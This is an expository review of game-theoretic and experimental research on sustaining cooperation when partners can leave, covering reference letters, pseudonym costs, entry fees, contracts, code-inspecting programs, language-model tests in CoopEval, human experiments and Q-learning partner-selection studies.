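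Recording which side left first doesn't establish which side defected. A defector can wait for its victim to leave, as it could to avoid an exit fee, and the log would then count against the victim. A better record would show how each agent acted before they separated, but someone has to check the agents' work and report on it honestly. Friedman and Resnick (2001) note in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that eBay users apparently hesitated to give negative feedback because they feared getting it in return.

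### Reference letters

Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2008) study a much simpler record in *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*. When an agent decides whether to stay, it also decides whether to give its partner a letter. The letter is valid for one round, and strangers can see only that it exists. In the equilibrium they analyse, agents give letters only after rounds in which both cooperated. Two strangers who both hold letters cooperate immediately, while in any other pair both agents defect for the first T rounds. If agents also gave letters during those rounds, a cheat could stay for one of them, collect a letter and exploit its next partner.

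An agent that returns to the pool with a letter lost its partner by chance, while one without a letter is either new or comes from a partnership that broke up or never reached cooperation. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium that uses letters in this way gives agents a higher payoff than the best one in which everyone goes through the same opening phase without letters.

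The gain can be small. For the trading example at r = 0.9, their equations give an average of 2.68 a round, up from 2.62. Newcomers arrive without letters, so only about 41% of the agents in the pool hold one, and 17% of new pairs can skip the two opening rounds. If newcomers started with a letter, everyone in the pool would hold one as long as nobody defected, and the average would be 3.

After a defection neither partner gives the other a letter, so the victim returns to the pool without one, just as the defector does. In equilibrium nobody defects and this does no harm, but agents that sometimes defect by mistake would impose a loss on their partners. If newcomers start with letters, a victim at r = 0.9 loses 3 in the round of the defection and about 4 more in the opening rounds with its next partner.

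Agents could instead vouch for any partner that cooperated. In the 2008 model, writing a letter doesn't lower the writer's payoff, so this rule would also be an equilibrium, and it would clear the victim. But the victim would need a letter from the agent that had just cheated it. In the published version, *Voluntarily separable repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with reference letters*, Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2012) report that partners will provide letters voluntarily even when doing so lowers their payoff somewhat.

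Giving newcomers letters also creates an opening for cheats. An agent that has lost its letter could pose as a newcomer and get another.

### When a new name is free

Friedman and Resnick model this problem with agents that meet a new partner every round and can see everything done under a given name. If names are permanent, a simple rule supports full cooperation. Each agent cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and defects against anyone who broke it. Defecting against a cheat counts as following the rule, so agents that punish cheats are not punished for it.

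In the trading example, an agent that cheats gains 2 and must then cooperate for one round while its partner defects, which earns it 0 instead of 3. This punishment deters cheating if the agent has at least a two-thirds chance of playing another round. The victim loses 3 once and is then treated like any other cooperator.

If agents can easily change names, a cheat can take a new one and be welcomed as a newcomer. In theory, agents could prevent this by all defecting forever once anyone defects, but then one malicious agent, or one person pressing the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody. Friedman and Resnick prove that when a small share of actions are mistakes or malicious, no equilibrium in a large population does much better than one in which all newcomers accept poor treatment from established agents until they have a good record of their own.

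Dues can waste less than opening rounds of mutual defection. If a newcomer in the trading example cooperates while an established agent defects, they earn 0 and 5. Their total of 5 compares with 6 from mutual cooperation and 2 from mutual defection. An agent also owes dues only when it takes a new name, whereas it repeats the opening rounds with every new partner. Friedman and Resnick point out that an established agent keeps its good record even if its partner cheats and disappears.

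A fee for each new name would let agents trust newcomers immediately. At r = 0.9, each agent has about a 95% chance of surviving to the next round. If nobody deals with a name that has a defection on its record, an agent that cheats gains 2 but has to buy a new name if it survives. To deter cheating, the fee must therefore be at least 2 / 0.95, or about 2.1. An honest agent pays this once in a lifetime of about 20 rounds and averages 2.89 a round, compared with 2.78 if it pays an entry cost for every partnership.

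The fee also keeps some honest agents out. An agent with only one job to trade would gain 2 from cooperation, less than the fee, so it would stay away. Friedman and Resnick raise this objection and propose a certificate that gives each person one permanent name in each marketplace or forum, without revealing who they are. An issuer checks that nobody gets two names in the same place, and encryption prevents the issuer from linking the name to the person. Newcomers would then need neither dues nor a fee.

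### Names for software agents

A rule of one name per person is harder to apply to software. An operator can open a new account for an agent or start another copy of it, so a thousand apparent newcomers may all belong to one company. If one copy defects, the others keep clean records. Copies that can arrange to meet each other could also build good records together before cheating others.

A permanent certificate would have to belong to something that is hard to duplicate, such as a registered company, because an operator could always make more copies of an agent if each copy got its own certificate. All the company's agents would share one record. The company would then have a reason to control every agent it runs, although one faulty agent could ruin the reputation of the rest.

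A fee or deposit for each name would work without identifying the operator. The fee or deposit would have to exceed what a copy can gain before potential partners can see its bad record, and a copy that can exploit ten partners at once can gain ten times as much.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, people have social norms, laws and institutions that limit failures of cooperation, but AI agents mostly lack equivalents.

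### A promise to leave

Agents can also try to make defection unprofitable by committing in advance to how they will respond. The simplest commitment is a binding promise to leave any partner that defects, which stops the victim from forgiving a defector to avoid another entry cost. With an entry cost of 2.22 at r = 0.9, the defector then expects to lose 0.9 × 2.22 = 2, as much as it gained by defecting.

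The promise has no effect on a hit-and-run agent in a market where starting again is free, because that agent wants to leave anyway. It can therefore supplement a costly start but not replace one. The partner has to be able to verify that the promise is binding, for example by inspecting the code that ends the partnership. Nobody else needs to know about the defection, because both partners saw it.

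### Agreements with compensation

A stronger commitment requires a defector to pay its victim. Suppose two agents agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector will pay the cooperator P. If P is above 2, defecting on a cooperator yields 5 − P, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector yields P, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each agent then does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, even if the two will never meet again. At P = 3, the victim earns as much as it would have from mutual cooperation.

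Drawing up the agreement may have a cost. In a single round, mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 more than mutual defection does, so the agreement is worthwhile if its total cost is less than 4 and the agents split it evenly. If the proposer bears the whole cost, the limit is 2, and each agent would rather wait for the other to propose. An agreement that covers a whole partnership at r = 0.9 is worth 20 to each agent, so the set-up cost matters much less.

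Compensation is fairer to victims than a separation deposit, because victims lose the deposit too. But to award compensation, the marketplace has to know who defected, while to enforce the deposit it only has to know that someone ended the partnership on purpose. If it can prove only half of all defections, P must be above 4 to deter them. The agents must also hand over the money in advance, or a hit-and-run agent could leave before paying.

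In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 agents propose contracts of this kind. The researchers fixed the form of each contract, the agents chose the size of the payment, and software collected it. In ten runs of a prisoner's dilemma, contracts raised the agents' average total payoff from 20 to 60. In a public goods game, all agents contributed fully in 80% of runs. In one run, however, an agent rejected the contract and contributed nothing, and the others followed.

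The agents did less well in a game where they picked apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby. Contracts raised the total harvest by about a third in five runs. When the agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, they did worse, so a more flexible contract isn't necessarily better.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents have a further option, because each can show the other its program before they play. Suppose both owners submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate and earn 3. An owner who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither owner gains by switching. This works in a single round, without a payment or a record. Conitzer and Oesterheld credit the idea to Tennenholtz (2004) and others, some as early as the 1980s.

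Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code is fragile. Two companies' agents will rarely have the same code, and a single difference leads both programs to defect.

A more flexible program, proposed by Oesterheld in 2019, cooperates 1% of the time without examining its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain with cooperation, so the chain lasts 100 levels on average. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both cooperate. In the trading example, a program that always defects would earn only about 1.04 against this one, because this one would cooperate just 1% of the time.

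These programs work only if the code a partner inspects is the code that runs. An operator could display a cooperative program and run another, or replace the program after inspection. Even genuine code may not be enough for a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that a partner can't easily interpret.

| Commitment | What someone has to verify |
|---|---|
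| Promise to leave after a defection | That the agent can't change its mind |
| Agreement with compensation | Who defected, and that the money is available |
| Program that reads the other's code | That the code on display is the code that runs |

### A theorem about four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares repetition with a fixed partner, reputation with changing partners, mediation and contracts. A mediator is a third party that can act for an agent, following a plan that everyone knows beforehand. In the trading example, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent whose partner delegates would then earn 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

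One theorem in the paper covers all four mechanisms. It starts from a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If every agent strictly prefers another outcome to this equilibrium, each mechanism can sustain that outcome in equilibrium, as Tewolde explains in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later account of the work. In the trading example, mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is better for both agents. The new equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that agents would still want to carry out their threats after a defection.

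In the paper's formal version, repetition and reputation need a high enough probability that the interaction will continue. Reputation also needs a complete history that includes what an agent's past partners did with their own partners, because otherwise agents can't tell cheating from justified punishment. With less information, the proof gives an equilibrium whose threats may not be credible. Mediation and contracts don't need future rounds. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

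The theorem doesn't extend to repeated interactions that agents can leave. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara showed that in such interactions, agents cannot all cooperate in the first round. The guarantee for repetition therefore depends on agents being unable to leave, while the guarantees for the other mechanisms depend on records or enforcement.

### The four mechanisms with language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested the mechanisms on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games. The models played four:

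- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5
- a traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

With repetition and reputation, each round was followed by another with probability 0.8, and the models saw the results of the last three rounds. With mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

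| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's own past | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, also past partners' histories | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

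Contracts did best on average, but repetition did better in the trust game. Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round, even though the models had access to each new partner's history.

The models also used agents' histories badly. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history, which is the opposite of making newcomers earn cooperation. If agents could have changed names freely, they could have gained by doing so after every round. But agents lacked a history only at the start, so the models may have cooperated less later partly because they had seen defections by then.

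More information made reputation less effective, although the theorem relies on that information. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, contrary to the theory. Tewolde suggests that the extra history became clutter and notes that the models had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting it. He cautions that the experiment compares particular versions of the mechanisms, so other versions might rank differently.

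The researchers then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Average payoffs rose to between 99% and 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 2% without a mechanism. This suggests that much of the earlier shortfall under those three mechanisms came from weaker models, especially GPT-4o, which often declined to delegate to a mediator even when that was clearly the best choice. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

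Contracts can also divide the gains very unequally. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These averages varied widely between runs, but they show that a binding agreement can raise total payoffs and still harm an agent that signed it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that toy games can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. Models react strongly to wording, have probably seen the classic games in training, and may recognise that they are being tested. Leaving out the games' names addresses only part of this. The experiment also gave the models no option to leave, so it can't show whether contracts would still beat repetition if agents could choose their partners.

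### What enforcement is worth

Supporters of leaving can reply that CoopEval made enforcement unrealistically easy. Every action was visible to the software, which carried out every payment at no cost. On a real marketplace, the translating agent might insist that its filler was an honest attempt, and someone would have to examine the work. Tewolde and colleagues note that payments between agents are often not possible. An agent can leave on suspicion alone, and it needs no third party to hold its money or keep its records.

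The value of enforcement depends on how long partnerships last. Without a third party, anonymous agents can at best come close to the highest average payoff that still deters defection, for example by raising the stakes gradually. Perfect enforcement would raise the average payoff to 3.

| r | Highest average without a third party | Most that enforcement can add per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
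| 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.80 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 2.98 | 0.02 |

At r = 0.99, a system of records or contracts leaves everyone worse off if it takes more than 0.02 from each agent per round. At r = 0.8, that limit rises to 0.5. When r is below 0.5, agents that rely only on staying and leaving can't sustain cooperation at all, so even a court or register that takes a lot from each agent could be worth having.

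## What people do when they can walk away

The calculations so far assume that agents maximise their own payoffs and, in most cases, see correctly what their partners did. People do neither reliably, so experiments with them help answer two questions on which the four views disagree: how much the alternative to staying matters, and what happens when partners make mistakes or misread each other.

Such experiments can measure cooperation among the pairs that stay together, or everyone's total payoff, including what people earn after a partnership ends. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose half of 100 pairs cooperate, earning 3 per person each round, and the other half defect, earning 1. If all the defecting pairs split up, cooperation among the remaining pairs rises from 50% to 100%, although nobody has become more cooperative. The average payoff rises from 2 to 2.5 if people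 earn 2 a round after leaving, but falls to 1.75 if they earn 0.5.

### Changing the payoff for leaving

Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, had 291 people at the University of Pittsburgh work in pairs on joint projects. Each partner chose whether to make an effort, which cost $1. The project succeeded 98% of the time if both did, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. Each partner got $2.50 from a success and $1 from a failure, and saw the result but not the other's choice. On average this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a partner gets $1.75 if only the other makes an effort, $1.47 if both do, $1.15 if neither does and $0.75 for making an effort alone.

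The continuation probability was 0.8. In most versions, either partner could permanently end the partnership, and both then received a fixed amount per round.

| Payoff for leaving | Pairs still together, rounds 2–5 | Cooperation among pairs still together | Cooperation in rounds 1–5, counting broken pairs as not cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving not possible | 100% | 42% | 42% |
| $0.75 | 97% | 58% | 57% |
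| $0.85 | 98% | 55% | 54% |
| $0.95 | 94% | 74% | 71% |
| $1.05 | 75% | 58% | 47% |
| $1.15 | 79% | 53% | 44% |
| $1.25 | 76% | 59% | 47% |
| $1.35 | 74% | 52% | 41% |

The option to leave raised cooperation in the first round of a partnership from 49% to 63%. Selection among pairs can't fully explain this, because cooperation already differed at the start of each session, before anyone had left. Wilson and Wu suggest that the option may prompt people to think ahead.

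The size of the payoff for leaving had no clear effect on cooperation among pairs still together, but it affected how often people left. Departures jumped once leaving paid more than $1, the least a defector could get in a round. Leaving for $1.05 was a poor choice, since mutual defection paid $1.15 on average.

Earnings are scaled so that mutual defection gives 0% and mutual cooperation gives 100%. Experienced subjects earned about 47% when leaving paid less than $1, and 24% when it paid $1.05. Their earnings then rose by about 10 percentage points for each additional 10 cents. People cooperated no more than before, so the rise came from the higher payoff for leaving. At $1.35 they earned 55%, but they would have earned 62.5% if every pair had split up immediately.

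These results are only a weak test of the first view. If partners had seen each other's actions, the condition for a fixed outside option would have allowed cooperation at all these values, since even $1.35 requires a continuation probability of only 0.70. But they saw only the project's result, so cooperation at $1.35 was not an equilibrium. Pairs that were still together at that value cooperated about half the time anyway. However, only one session of 16 people played that version, and the same is true of the $0.95 version, which had the most cooperation.

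### Leaving for a new partner

A fixed payoff for leaving also rules out hit-and-run, because someone who leaves has no new partner to exploit. *Flexibility and Reputation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Honhon and Hyndman, 2020) compared three ways of matching people. Cooperation was highest with fixed partners, lowest with random matching, and in between when people could end a partnership. This fits the first view's claim that people have less incentive to cooperate when they can leave than when partners are fixed. It also fits the second view's claim that choosing when to leave is better than changing partners regardless of how they behaved.

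Boone and Macy (1999), in *Unlocking the Doors of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a card game to try to separate two effects of an option to leave: players depended less on their partners' future help, but could more easily play with the partners they wanted. Dependence and selectivity both increased cooperation, though for different players, and the option did not change the overall rate. In a second experiment, Boone and Macy compared optional with compulsory separation, so that the option added selectivity without reducing dependence. Players then cooperated more when separation was optional, but only if they played defensively.

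The option to leave can also lower payoffs. In *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships*, people played a two-person version of the newsvendor game, in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand. They earned more on average when they had to stay with their partner than when they could leave for another. Comparing only the longest-lasting voluntary pairs with all the compulsory pairs would bias the result in favour of the freedom to leave, because many of the other voluntary pairs had already broken up because of bad experiences.

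### Refusing to play and cancelling a deal

*Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) compared an option to stay out of a single interaction with an option to cancel it afterwards. Each person in a pair had 20 tokens, each worth 3 points to its holder if kept or 2 points to each partner if contributed. Each person would earn 60 points if both kept everything and 80 if both contributed everything.

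With no option to refuse, 68 people contributed an average of 22% of their tokens. An option to take 61 points before playing made no difference. When people could see both contributions and cancel the deal, leaving both partners with 61 points, they contributed 47%. Those who had contributed more than their partner cancelled 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the others.

But at least one partner cancelled in 76% of pairs, so the large rise in contributions brought at most a small gain in earnings. Average earnings were about 64.4 points without the option to cancel and could have been at most about 65.5 with it, even if every pair that went ahead had contributed everything.

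Cancelling also differs from leaving because it takes back the defector's gain. If a marketplace held both agents' work until each had inspected the other's and agreed to the trade, hit-and-run would be impossible. Leaving after the trade would not prevent it, so the experiment supports the second view only where agents can check work before using it.

The option to stay out didn't raise cooperation because people who had cooperated in an earlier game were about as likely to take part as those who had defected, even though the cooperators expected more of the others to cooperate (48%, compared with 31%). People who liked taking risks were more likely to take part. Raising the safe payoff from 61 to 70 points cut participation from 86% to 50%, but contributions stayed at about 22%. Nosenzo and Tufano note that Orbell and Dawes (1993) found more cooperation when people could decline to play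 a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the result may depend on details of the game.

They also describe an experiment by Aimone and colleagues (2013) that grouped people by how much of their private returns they would sacrifice. Cooperators were willing to sacrifice more, and contributions rose. This is some evidence for costly signals, though it comes from groups rather than partnerships that either side could end.

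In other experiments, people could sit out one round and return later. Hauk (1999), in *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option*, had students play ten-round games with six partners at once. The payoffs were 7 for defecting on a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −6 for cooperating with a defector. Letting players sit out for a payoff of 0 clearly increased cooperation, and players quickly learned to exclude defectors.

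In another version, mutual defection paid 1, so sitting out was worse than defecting. People cooperated much less than in the original game without the option to sit out. This comparison doesn't isolate the option's effect, because the payoff for mutual defection changed too. Hauk attributes much of the difference to people's dislike of losses, which led them to risk cooperating to avoid −1 but settle for a safe gain of 1.

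Most of the students also treated partners with identical histories differently, cooperating with one and defecting against another. Models in which each agent follows one fixed rule, such as Out-for-Tat, therefore describe people only approximately at best.

*Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game* (My and Chalvignac, 2010) also found that an option to sit out could stop contributions from declining over time if it paid enough. So good alternatives don't always harm cooperation, at least when people can come back.

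### Who loses when a partnership ends

Wilson and Wu also tested rules that gave the two partners different payoffs after a break-up. Under one rule, the person who left got $1.25 a round and the other got $0.75. Among experienced subjects, 89% left at the first opportunity, for fear of being left. When both left at once, a coin toss decided who got more, so they averaged $1, less than mutual defection would have paid.

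A second rule gave $1.25 to the person who left and $1.35 to the other. This is like a small exit fee, and much as the earlier argument against such fees predicts, people left failing partnerships less often but defected more. After making an effort and seeing the project fail, 9% left and 49% defected, compared with 27% and 25% in the versions where both partners received the same payoff above $1.

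The version that paid both partners $0.75 after a break-up resembles a separation deposit, because each received less than mutual defection would have paid. Experienced subjects cooperated 51% of the time in the first five rounds under this rule, compared with 83% under a third rule, which paid $1.25 to whichever partner had cooperated more and $0.75 to the other. Payoffs under the third rule were the highest in the experiment, at 77% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

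This is the strongest support for the fourth view among these experiments. But only 27 people played under the third rule, and the computer assigned blame using a complete record of both players' actions, which a real marketplace would rarely have.

### When a failure is weak evidence

The value of leaving after a bad result depends on how much the result reveals about the partner. In Wilson and Wu's experiment, when one partner made an effort, the project failed 2% of the time if the other did too and 50% of the time if not. If half of all partners make an effort, a player who made an effort and saw the project fail can infer a probability of about 96% that the partner did not. If the partner makes an effort in 99% of rounds, that probability is only about 20%.

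Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, gave 316 people in Jena a task in which failures were much less informative about a partner's effort. Each partner chose an effort from 0 to 10, and the project's chance of success was √(total effort/22). Two partners who each put in 5 would fail 33% of the time, compared with 52% if one of them put in nothing. That difference is too small for the result of one round to reveal much.

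People played 32 rounds with three successive partners. In each round they could join the common project or work alone, and those who left could return later. In two versions, those who worked alone received a bonus equivalent to 2 or 4 units of free effort.

| Alternative to the common project | Rounds with both partners in it | Average payoff when both were in it | Average payoff working alone | Average payoff over all rounds |
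|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.9 | – | 7.9 |
| Work alone, with no chance of success | 98% | 8.0 | −1.1 | 7.9 |
| Work alone, no bonus | 87% | 8.0 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Work alone, bonus of 2 | 63% | 8.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Work alone, bonus of 4 | 30% | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Over all rounds, people earned less when leaving was easy, even though the payoff from working alone had gone up. The loss does not show up among pairs working together. Some of it fell on people who stayed in the common project after their partner had left. They earned between 2.7 and 4.0 on average in the versions with an alternative. The drop in average payoff is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest, because they appear to count each person's 32 rounds as separate observations.

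People left more often after a failure, even after accounting for their beliefs about their partner's effort. They also underestimated, by 20 to 29 percentage points, the chance that their partner would stay. When the bonus was 4, in 49 of 61 cases the person who left had expected enough effort from their partner to make staying worthwhile if the partner stayed too. People whose partner had left worked no harder when that partner came back.

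Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that making exit difficult can raise welfare by preventing wasteful separations. Their results support this when failures are common and it is hard to tell who caused them. The results don't show that people would be better off tied to a partner who had clearly defected.

### Leaving at once or forgiving

Mistakes also raise the cost of deterring defection. Suppose the two trading agents leave after any apparent defection, and at r = 0.9 one of them misreads careful work as filler in 5% of rounds. The chance that their partnership continues falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and its average length falls from 10 rounds to 6.9. Using 0.855 in the entry cost formula gives a minimum of

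2 / 0.855 = 2.34,

and the average payoff is

3 − (1 − 0.855) × 2.34 = 2.66.

If an agent really sent filler by mistake, the pair would also earn 5 instead of 6 in that round. At a rate of 5%, each agent would lose another 0.025 a round on average.

The agents could instead forgive the first apparent defection in a partnership and separate after the second. Partnerships would then last 9.0 rounds on average. But an agent could make that first defection on purpose and lose only the difference between a partnership with 9.0 expected rounds and one with 6.9. That difference is worth about 24% of an entry cost, so the entry cost would have to be 2.34 / 0.237, or about 9.9, to deter the first defection.

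| Rule at r = 0.9 | Average length of a partnership | Entry cost needed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once, no misreading | 10 rounds | 2.22 | 2.78 |
| Leave at once, 5% misreading | 6.9 rounds | 2.34 | 2.66 |
| Forgive once, 5% misreading | 9.0 rounds | 9.88 | 1.91 |

Leaving at once is better as a general rule, but it can be the wrong choice for an individual agent. Forgiving an apparent defection saves an entry cost of 2.34 if it was a mistake, but loses 3 in the next round if the partner is a defector that stays. Forgiving is therefore better when more than about 56% of apparent defections are mistakes. In a population where everyone cooperates, every apparent defection is a mistake, so each agent would want to forgive, but if all agents forgave, an agent could gain by defecting.

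Compensation can resolve this conflict. Suppose the agent that appears to have defected must do extra work in the next round, which lowers its payoff by 2.22 and raises its partner's by the same amount. A deliberate defector gains 2 and expects to lose 0.9 × 2.22 = 2. With an entry cost of 2.22, it has no reason to leave instead of doing the work. Misreadings then no longer end partnerships, and the average payoff returns to 2.78. But both agents must agree on what appeared to happen, or either could falsely complain to get free work.

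Wilson and Wu's subjects were more forgiving when the rules protected the more cooperative partner. After making an effort and seeing a failure, 67% made an effort again, compared with 48% when both partners received the same payoff above $1 for leaving. People who can expect fair treatment if a partnership ends may be more willing to give it another chance.

### An experiment to separate the views

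None of these experiments charged people an entry fee for each new partnership, so they did not test the third view's main claim. A direct test could use the trading payoffs, a continuation probability of 0.9, and random rematching without visible records. People in different groups would pay 0, 1.5 or 3 to start each partnership. The experimenters would return the money in equal shares, so that the fee changed incentives without making the group poorer. In half of the groups, the computer would misreport careful work as filler in 5% of rounds.

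If entry fees work by deterring hit-and-run defection, first-round cooperation should rise sharply between fees of 1.5 and 3, because the minimum fee needed to deter it is 2.22 without misreporting and 2.34 with it. Cooperation should also be much lower in groups with free entry than among fixed partners. If leaving defectors is enough to sustain cooperation, most people should already cooperate when entry is free, while defectors accumulate in the matching pool. Additional groups with free entry and visible records would test whether information can replace the fee.

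An experiment could measure selection by blocking a random fifth of decisions to leave and keeping those pairs together for several more rounds. Comparing them with people who were allowed to leave would show how often separations ended partnerships that would have recovered.

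## Whether artificial agents learn and follow stay-or-leave rules

Learning algorithms start without the habits of trust and suspicion that people bring to an experiment, so researchers can use them to test whether an agent learns from payoffs alone when to stay and when to leave. Language models have dispositions from their training, and experiments with them can test whether they use an option to leave sensibly when nobody tells them how. For either kind of agent, a rule that works among similar agents may fail against an opponent trained to exploit it.

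### Learning when a stranger's last move is visible

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, had 20 agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in episodes of 20 rounds. Before each round, an agent could leave for a random new partner. It knew only its partner's last action, which a new partner had taken in a game with someone else.

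The agents used Q-learning. For each situation and each possible action, an agent estimates how many points it will earn over the rest of the episode, and it updates these estimates with experience. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With the settings used here, it took the action with the lower estimate 27% of the time when the two differed by 1 point, and 5% of the time when they differed by 3.

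At first the agents learned to defect and changed partners often. By about episode 3,000, many had learned either to stay with everyone or to follow Out-for-Tat. They began to cooperate only after this, some unconditionally and others by playing tit-for-tat. Nearly 80% cooperated by episode 100,000, and the rate later settled at about 85%. When the researchers reassigned partners at random every round, defection quickly became dominant.

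The agents learned which partners to stay with before they learned to cooperate, because staying with a cooperator benefits an agent whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperating benefits an agent only once enough others stay with cooperators. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, mutual defection declined sooner, but the final level of cooperation was similar.

Hit-and-run is also much less attractive when agents can see a stranger's last move. An agent that has just defected gets 1 instead of 5 if its next partner plays tit-for-tat. The experiment therefore supports keeping records as well as letting agents leave, although the record here is only one move long.

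### Learning with no information about strangers

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed this record. An agent knew nothing about its partner in the first round of a partnership, but knew the partner's last action from the second round on. It could follow one policy in the first round and another in all later rounds.

The population, payoffs and episode length were the same as before. Agents gave a payoff in round 20 the same weight as one in round 1, and corrected each estimate by a twentieth of its error. An agent that expected 40 after an action and then earned 50 would raise its estimate to 40.5.

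| Episodes | First round with a partner | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Agents learn to defect, then stay with everyone or only with partners who defected | Agents mostly leave |
| 100 to 10,000 | Little change | Defection grows, and agents follow Out-for-Tat or always leave |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Little change | Out-for-Tat becomes the most common rule |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Little change | Unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat replace defection |
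| After 1 million | Agents defect and mostly stay | Agents mostly cooperate, and either follow Out-for-Tat or always stay |

Cooperation reached 75% after 5 million episodes and stayed near that level. About a quarter of the agents still changed partners each round. With random reassignment, the agents again learned to defect.

Agents can learn to cooperate without any information about strangers, but they learn very slowly. Five million episodes amount to 100 million rounds per agent, compared with 2 million in the first 100,000 episodes of the earlier study. An agent would have to do this learning in a simulation before it entered a real marketplace.

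Staying only with partners who defected can make sense, because an agent that has just defected on a cooperator can gain by leaving, a tactic known as hit-and-run. The trust-building strategies of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also prescribe this stay-or-leave rule in the opening rounds.

### Whether one opening defection is enough

By the trust-building condition, one opening round of defection can't deter cheating with these payoffs, yet the learning agents settled on one. Their horizon was different, since every episode lasted exactly 20 rounds and chance never ended a partnership, but cheating could still earn more. Two agents that defect once and then cooperate earn 1 + 19 × 3 = 58 each. An agent that defects for two rounds with each partner and then leaves can earn 1 + 5 every two rounds, or 60 in total.

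Tit-for-tat probably explains the difference. An agent that plays tit-for-tat from the second round responds to the opening defection by defecting again, and then cooperates from the third round if its partner cooperated in the second. An exploiter gets only 1 from it in the second round. Suppose a share x of strangers cooperate unconditionally from the second round and the rest play tit-for-tat. Over 20 rounds, the average totals are

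exploiter: 10 × (1 + 5x + 1 − x) = 20 + 40x

agent that cooperates from the second round and always stays: 58x + 55(1 − x) = 55 + 3x.

Exploitation is advantageous only when x is above about 95%, so a few tit-for-tat agents can replace the second opening round, much as late cooperators did in the mixed populations described earlier. But they can't make up the whole population, because two tit-for-tat agents that begin with mutual defection will keep defecting until one leaves or tries something else.

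The agents could detect only whether they were in the first round of a partnership, so they couldn't learn a special rule for round 20, the last round of each episode. If they had been able to count rounds, the fixed episode length could have caused another problem, because an agent gains by defecting in a known last round.

Russell and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could have separate policies for the first, second and later rounds. Most then learned to defect twice before cooperating, in line with the theory. But mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. The extra round of defection explains little of the drop, since a pair that never separated would still cooperate in 18 of 20 rounds instead of 19. According to the paper, the wider choice of strategies and frequent changes of partner made it harder for agents to tell which strategies would do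 well in the long run.

The small population also makes leaving a stronger punishment than it would be in a large marketplace. Once most agents have stable partners, a defector that leaves finds few others available, and if only one pair has split up, its two members are matched with each other again. Leung and Turrini found almost the same results with 40 and 60 agents as with 20, but their agents could see a stranger's last move.

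### Finding the cheapest opening

Berker and Conitzer model repeated games with restarts, in which all agents follow the same planned sequence of actions and start again with someone else after any deviation. They calculate that the best stable sequence opens with a finite "hazing period" of lower payoffs, followed by the same action forever.

When future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, a sequence is stable if the total payoff given up in earlier rounds always exceeds the gain from deviating. In the trading example, this condition requires at least two opening defections, as does the trust-building condition.

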